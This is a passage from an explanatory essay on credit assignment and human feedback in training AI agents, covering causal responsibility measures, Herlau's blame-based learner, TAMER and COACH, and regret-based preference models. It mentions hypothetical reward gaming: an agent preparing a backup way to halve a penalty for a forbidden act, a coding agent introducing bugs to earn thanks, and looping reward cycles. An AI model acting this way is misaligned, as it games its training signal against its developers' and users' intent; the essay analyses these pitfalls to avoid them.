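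For harmful outcomes the incentive is worse, because an agent can halve the penalty for doing something forbidden by preparing a second way to do it. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their measure to prevent this, but they meant it to hold agents accountable, not to help them learn. The measure always gives a lone agent a degree of responsibility of 1 for an outcome it caused, so basing reward on the measure is the same as basing it on the outcome, and the developer still has only one number for the whole run.

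### A reckless step that worked

Suppose an agent edits a live database without testing the change first, and the edit works. Compared with making no edit, the untested edit caused the success, and its degree of responsibility is 1. But reinforcing it would make the agent more likely to skip testing in the future, which is undesirable.

A possible repair is to average the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does. If untested edits work 70% of the time and tested ones 95%, and nothing else could fix the problem, their expected degrees of responsibility for success are 0.7 and 0.95. The average must use what the agent knew before the edit, because a successful edit's expected degree of responsibility returns to 1 once we know that it worked.

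Both figures are positive, so the learner still needs something to compare them with. If the agent tests half of its edits, its average is 0.825. Subtracting this average gives −0.125 for an untested edit and +0.125 for a tested one. These are the edits' advantages, so in this case the repaired measure is only a longer way to calculate the advantage.

With a backup, the two measures differ, but the averaged one is no better for training. In the backup version of the population task, a working first fetch has an expected degree of 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 under Halpern's later version, and a failed one has 0. Averaging removes the effect of luck in the calculation, but it still favours a working first fetch, which doesn't affect the chance of success.

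The two measures also differ when the agent's beliefs are wrong. An agent that thinks untested edits work 99% of the time would get an expected degree of 0.99 for making one, so training on its own beliefs would preserve its overconfidence. The advantage depends on how often such edits actually work. We may want to excuse an agent for an honest mistake, but we still want training to correct the mistake.

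### What causal credit is good for

The best argument for causal credit in training is that it could reduce noise. In most long runs, many steps have no effect on the result, but ordinary methods still give them credit or blame by chance. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of the training update has an upper limit, which depends on how many steps have non-zero credit. If only 2 steps in 100 matter and their contributions are uncorrelated, the limit is 2% of what it would be if all 100 contributed.

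Comparing two runs with the same chance events reduces the variance further. Li and colleagues estimate that the variance of a step's credit is proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two runs' returns. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore cut the variance to a tenth of its value at zero correlation. They expect little benefit when most steps matter or when rewards follow immediately.

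This argument supports identifying steps that have no effect, but it doesn't show that credit should differ from the advantage, because a step that can't affect the return already has an advantage of zero. The noise comes from errors in estimating that advantage, and a perfect critic would also remove it.

Causes are more clearly useful for explaining a result to a person. If a user asks where the agent got the population figure, the answer is the first source, even if the fetch had an advantage of zero. The user needs to know this if the source turns out to be unreliable.

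A developer's aim may also itself be about causes. "Don't cause harm" is different from "minimise the harm that occurs", because some harm will occur whatever the agent does. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) presents a learner for this kind of aim. In the test case, Albert can camp at a safe site, for a reward of 10, or at an unsafe one, which is easier to reach, for a reward of 20. A campfire at the unsafe site burns down the forest, which adds a reward of −100. If Albert doesn't burn down the forest, a pyromaniac eventually will. The total is −90 for camping safely and −80 for camping unsafely, so an ordinary learner chooses the unsafe site and burns down the forest.

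Herlau's learner changes the penalty at the end of each run. It uses a causal model, which the designer supplies, and the original Halpern–Pearl definition to list the actual causes of the fire. It then asks how far the agent brought each cause forward:

blame = 1 − (expected time until the event, given the action) / (longest expected time the agent could have achieved).

The penalty is 100 times the highest blame for any of the causes. Herlau uses time because a run ends when the forest burns. If the agent burns it first, the pyromaniac never gets the chance, so a measure based on how often each event occurs could make it look as if the agent controlled the pyromaniac's behaviour.

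Under the formula, blame also depends on earlier choices. An agent that does something dangerous remains to blame even if its later steps are faultless, unless it gets back to safety. A driver who is usually reckless but has an accident on a day when they drive carefully gets no blame for it.

In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10% chance of striking at each step. The learner estimated a blame of 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire, which reversed the order of the two choices:

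| Choice | Ordinary reward | Reward with blame |
|---|---|---|
| Camp safely | 10 − 100 = −90 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |
| Camp unsafely | 20 − 100 = −80 | 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 |

Herlau trained each kind of learner 50 times and tested every trained agent on 100 runs. The causal learner's ordinary reward averaged −90.008 and the ordinary learner's −80.000, so the causal learner reliably gave up about 10 points to avoid starting the fire. In a harder version, where the agent's actions sometimes had no effect, the causal learner averaged −90.640 and the ordinary learner −82.286.

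The test is tiny, and the designer had to specify the causal model and how events in the run affect it. The formula might also behave differently if the agent had more options. For example, if the agent could call a ranger who would delay the pyromaniac for a long time, but only camped safely instead, it would fall well short of the longest possible delay, and the formula would assign it blame for the pyromaniac's fire. That would conflict with Herlau's principle that one isn't to blame for events one did not cause.

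Herlau acknowledges that the method works by modifying the reward, and that other changes to the reward could also prevent the bad behaviour. Herlau claims only that a formal definition of cause should guide the change. The learner then uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action. Causation therefore helps define the agent's goal, but ordinary value estimates still determine which steps training favours.

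### Reading a person's mark as a reward or an advantage

When a person marks a step as good, the learner also has to interpret the mark. The simplest interpretation is that it is a reward, whose total the agent should maximize. TAMER, a framework Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, instead learns to predict the feedback a person would give each action, then picks the action with the highest prediction without looking further ahead. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes this as treating feedback as the value of the action under a fixed, ideal policy. The feedback for an action should therefore not depend on how the agent currently behaves.

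MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested that assumption. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and then gave feedback after every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest. The table shows the average feedback for the first step of that round, with what we would expect if people compared the step with the dog's usual behaviour or with the best possible behaviour:

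| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Compared with usual behaviour | Compared with best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | positive | negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | zero | negative |
| Good | −10.8 | negative | negative |

People praised the step if their dog had behaved badly before, and punished the same step otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, because it compares an action with what the agent usually does. The advantage explains why people praised the dog that had been bad, but not why they punished the alright dog for doing what it always did. They may have been comparing the step both with the dog's past behavior and with what they wanted it to do.

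The advantage also matches some useful training strategies. Suppose three actions have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 0.3, so a trainer would praise it. Once the agent always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −0.4, so the trainer would discourage it. The best action's advantage shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback.

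MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons.

In another test, the researchers first gave TAMER many rewards for staying still near the ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing so. The robot then started to move. The smaller reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying was, whereas any positive feedback makes COACH more likely to repeat the behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, because the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suited COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended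 the approach to deep neural networks, with the person again acting as the critic.

If feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves, old feedback can become misleading. A step that was praised for improving on the agent's poor earlier behavior may deserve criticism after more training, but a stored dataset will still contain the praise. People who rate an unfamiliar agent's steps may also not know how it usually behaves, so they may judge the steps by some other standard.

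### Reading a mark as a message

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people expect learners to maximise rewards or to interpret them. In their example, a dog called Fido gets a biscuit from his owner for every step along the path to the house. Fido learns to go inside if he takes each biscuit to mean "that was right", but if he only wants biscuits, he learns to walk back and forth on the path forever. If a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −0.5, each round trip earns 0.5, so Fido never has a reason to finish. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle.

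Similarly, a user might thank a coding agent every time it fixes a bug. An agent that treated the thanks as a reward could get more by introducing bugs and then fixing them.

Ho and colleagues describe a learner that avoids the trap by working out which behaviour the teacher wants. For each possible target policy, it calculates

P(target, given the feedback) ∝ P(target) × P(feedback, given the target),

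where the last term is the product of the probabilities of the feedback on each step. It then chooses the action that is most likely to be correct. The biscuits are evidence about the target, so repeating a rewarded step brings no further benefit.

Three sets of experiments with virtual dogs tested how people teach. In the first, participants gave feedback on single actions. In the second, they taught a dog programmed to improve. In the third, they taught algorithms that either maximised the feedback or interpreted it, which tested whether people adapted to a learner that exploited their rewards. In all three sets, people strongly tended to use feedback as communication. An earlier report, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had reached the same conclusion from two experiments.

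Later work by Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, similarly reports that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

A person who marks a step might mean that it was correct, that it was better than the agent's usual behaviour, or that it caused the outcome. A learner that assumes the wrong meaning will learn the wrong thing, even if it avoids reward cycles.

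### Preferences between runs

Developers more often ask people to choose between two pieces of behaviour than to mark single steps. The usual method assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the segment with less regret:

regret = sum over the steps of (value of the best available action − value of the action taken).

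Here both values are calculated on the assumption that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, one car is speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher reward so far, but the second has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

Judging by regret also separates good decisions from good luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an equal chance of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is the better choice if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. People who always prefer the larger reward would rank a win above the safe action and a loss below it in both cases, so their choices wouldn't reveal whether gambling was wise. People who judge by regret would prefer the better decision even when it turned out badly.

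Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short segments of a delivery van's route on a grid. The prediction error was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the usual total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model. When they trained policies on small portions of the data, the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often. With more data, both models did well.

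The improvement in prediction is modest, and the van task involved no chance events, so the experiment couldn't test whether people forgive bad luck. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that they often don't. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. The two models also make the same prediction for complete attempts at a task that start from the same point and involve no chance, so they differ less when people compare complete attempts.

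A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), examined what happens if people judge by regret but the training method assumes they judge by reward. The method then learns an estimate of each action's advantage relative to the best action and treats it as a reward. This does no harm if the estimate is exact, because the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so an agent maximizes its total reward by taking the best action each time.

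Errors in the estimated advantages can bring back Fido's problem. Suppose every estimate is 0.1 too high, and the agent can return to an earlier state in ten steps whose true advantages add up to −0.5. Each loop then adds 0.5 to the agent's total reward, so it gains more by looping than by finishing the task. If the true advantages added up to less than −1, looping would still lower the total. Knox and colleagues recommend simply choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage. Adding 0.1 to every estimate doesn't change which action that is.

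They argue that this may help explain why training chatbots on human preferences works. Developers commonly learn a score from people's choices between single replies, then train the model to maximise the score of each reply without considering later turns. This would ignore the rest of the conversation if the score were a reward, but if it is an advantage, people have already taken later turns into account.

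That depends on people being able to recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues accept that people without expertise are less likely to do so. The user in the population-density task sees only the final answer, so their approval can't show whether trying a second source was a good decision.
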